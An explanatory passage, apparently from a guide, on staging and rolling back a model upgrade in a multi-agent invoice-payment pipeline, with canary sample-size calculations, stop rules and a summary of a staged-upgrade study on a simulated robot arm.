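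n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

This assumes groups of equal size. In a canary release, the old version handles far more invoices, so its success rate is known more precisely and the new version needs fewer. For a company with 10,000 invoices a month, the calculation gives:

| Share sent to the new version | Invoices it has to handle | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,330 | 80 days |
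| 10% | about 1,380 | 41 days |
| 25% | about 1,590 | 19 days |
| 50% | about 2,210 | 13 days |

A 5% canary would therefore still be running when Anthropic's 60-day notice period ended. Someone also has to check whether the decisions were right, and an invoice paid by mistake may look fine until the supplier or an auditor complains, which can take longer than the trial.

Large failures show up much sooner: if the new version succeeds only 80% of the time, about 70 invoices per version are enough to detect the drop. It therefore makes sense to use the small canary to look for serious faults in real actions, and to measure small differences in the shadow run and the wider release.

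### Assigning whole runs to one version

The company might be tempted to put the 5% rule into the component that sends requests to the provider. Each of the four agents would then have a 5% chance of using the new model on each invoice, assuming one call per agent. The chance that at least one agent uses it is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Suppose a company tests a new model in a four-agent invoice pipeline by having each agent independently use it for 5% of invoices. About 1,850 of every 10,000 invoices would then involve the new model, nearly four times the 500 the company intended. Almost all of them would pass through a mixture of agents on the old and new models. The chance that all four agents use the new model is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, so the company could run this canary for years without testing the pipeline it wants to release.

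The scaffold should choose a model version when an invoice arrives and use it for every agent until the payment is sent, including for retries and cases that wait overnight. Invoices that started on the old version should finish on it.

Assigning each invoice to a single version may still separate related invoices. In the earlier example, a supplier sends one invoice for €9,900 and then another for €300 on the same order. If the old version handles the first and the new version the second, each might process its invoice as an ordinary one below the €10,000 limit, even though the two total €10,200. Assigning each supplier to one version keeps related invoices together.

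Grouping invoices by supplier makes the sample less informative, because invoices from one supplier tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of invoices per supplier and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 invoices per supplier and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a company would need nearly twice as many invoices.

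### Deciding when to stop

Someone watching a canary can always find a reason to wait another day. The company should therefore write down in advance what ends each stage. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the new version does | Continue when | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, two weeks | Decides copies of all invoices | Staff have judged the disagreements | It would have paid an invoice above €10,000 that no person saw |
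| Canary, 5% of suppliers | Handles real invoices, with payments held for a day | 500 invoices are complete | One such approval, or 11 errors in the first 100 invoices |
| Wider release, 25% and then 50% | Handles real invoices at normal speed | The planned sample is complete | One such payment, or a success rate clearly below the old version's |
| Full release | Handles everything, with the old version ready | The old version's retirement is near | The same conditions |

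The limit is 11 errors because a version that is right 95% of the time would make about five errors in 100 invoices, and would make 11 or more by chance only about 1% of the time. The one-day hold gives staff time to cancel a bad payment before the bank sends it. The company should also watch cost, processing time and the number of invoices sent to a person, because all three can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same.

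If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on one look at the data, checking the success rate every day for 30 days raises the overall chance. The company can wait for the planned sample before judging small differences, or use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks. One violation of the ban on unapproved payments above €10,000 is enough to stop the rollout without a statistical test.

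### Staged upgrades of a simulated robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a complete upgrade procedure and tested it on a simulated robot arm in *Governed Capability Evolution*. They replaced the arm's skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects but kept the agent that used them the same. This is roughly the reverse of a model swap, so the study is more informative about the upgrade stages than about failure rates in an invoice pipeline.

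Each new skill enters a register of inactive candidates. The system then checks whether it can still call the skill, whether existing rules cover everything the skill may do, whether the skill's behavior has changed suspiciously, and whether the system could recover if the skill failed. Candidates that pass go through isolated tests and a shadow run before activation. The system monitors activated skills and can restore the old ones.

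Qin and colleagues created 18 good upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The initial checks accepted all the good ones and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. Later stages caught the other six, which had fallen just within the limits of the initial checks. One kind, for example, raised the anomaly rate by 0.04 when the alarm was set at 0.05.

They then ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds and compared three policies:

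| | Never upgrade | Upgrade immediately | Staged upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations in the last round | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged procedure prevented unsafe activations in every round. On average, staged upgrades added 1.9 points to the success rate, about a quarter of the 7.4 points added by immediate upgrades. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the staged procedure preserved most of the benefit of upgrading. The difference could be chance (p = 0.094), and they calculate that 25 to 30 seeds would be needed to settle it.

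A further experiment suggests that stricter checks could reject more good upgrades. The procedure caught every faulty upgrade at all three levels of strictness, but a rate that Qin and colleagues call "false accept" rose from 54% to 64%. Since the procedure accepted no faulty upgrades, and going by their explanation, this rate seems to be the share of good upgrades it rejected.

The shadow run was worth having. It supplied 40% of all detected problems, including unstable retries that the isolated tests missed completely. Qin and colleagues also estimated what would happen without each stage:

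| Stage removed | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 79.6% |
| Isolated tests | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Shadow run | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Recovery check before activation | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Monitoring after activation | 10.4% | 52.1% |

They recalculated most of these figures from the logs of the full procedure instead of rerunning the system. In the two cases they reran, the results differed by less than 2 points. They describe the loss of monitoring as the most damaging change, but removing the isolated tests led to more unsafe activations.

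The faulty upgrades were also designed to fail in ways the four checks look for. The invoice company's freight problem would be harder to find because the new reading agent still sends a number called "amount", breaks no rule and works as reliably as before. The new agent would probably pass the initial checks, but a shadow run of the whole pipeline would show the same invoice going to a person in one version and straight to payment in the other.

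### What a rollback can't undo

About a fifth of the rollbacks in the robot experiment failed, even though the system was designed to support them. The recovery check before activation made a large difference, so the invoice company should rehearse its rollback before the canary begins. The rehearsal should include running invoices through the restored pipeline, because getting the pipeline working again is harder than switching the model name back.

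Suppose the new reading agent has been reporting freight in a separate field. The new checking agent sees that Supplier 212's amounts now match its orders exactly, so it deletes the note that allows 3% for freight. A week later, the company rolls back for an unrelated reason. The old reading agent includes freight in the amount again, and the checking agent finds an invoice 2.4% above the order and no allowance in the notes. The pipeline now holds every invoice from Supplier 212, which it didn't do under either version before the rollback.

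Restoring last week's notes file would bring back the allowance but erase everything the agents had recorded since. If another supplier had changed its bank account that week, the restored file would contain the old account, and the company could send money there by mistake.

A more careful rollback needs records that the company must start keeping before the upgrade:

- a dated copy of the notes file from just before the switch
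- a label on every note, message and payment with the version that produced it
- the original invoices, emails and staff decisions behind the notes.

Staff can then start from the dated copy and add back the entries written by people or by the old version. They can check the new version's entries against the original documents, which were also the better basis for repairing notes in Goyal and Ray's experiments. However, if the old checking agent wrote a note after reading a mistaken one from the new agent, its label would look harmless. Recording which notes each agent had read would help trace such cases.

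It is cleaner to give the new version a separate notes file during the canary. This works well when the company assigns each supplier to a single version, because most notes concern only one supplier. Staff would have to copy general information, such as a change in tax rules, into both files. If the canary succeeds, the company merges the new file into the old one, and any later rollback has to rely on the labels.

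Restoring the old model doesn't undo actions the new version has already taken outside the pipeline, so these need to be repaired separately. The company still has to find the €10,090 payment that the new pipeline made without approval, have a person review it, and ask for the money back if it was wrong. An email promising a supplier that it would be paid by Friday is still a commitment after the rollback. If the new version approved payments that haven't been sent yet, the company should hold them until the old version or a person has checked them again.

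A rollback doesn't always have to remove the new model completely. Qin and colleagues distinguish removing an upgrade from returning it to shadow mode or restricting it to lower-risk work. The invoice company could let the new approval agent keep handling invoices under €500 while staff investigate its mistakes on larger ones.

Every kind of rollback requires the old model to be available. If the company upgrades from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, it can go back until at least September 2027. If it upgrades from Opus 4.5, it can't go back after January 22, 2027. If it starts the upgrade on the day Anthropic gives notice of the old model's retirement, it would have 60 days. Two weeks of shadow testing and a 41-day canary at 10% would take 55 of those days, leaving five to release the new version to everyone and find any problem that requires a rollback.
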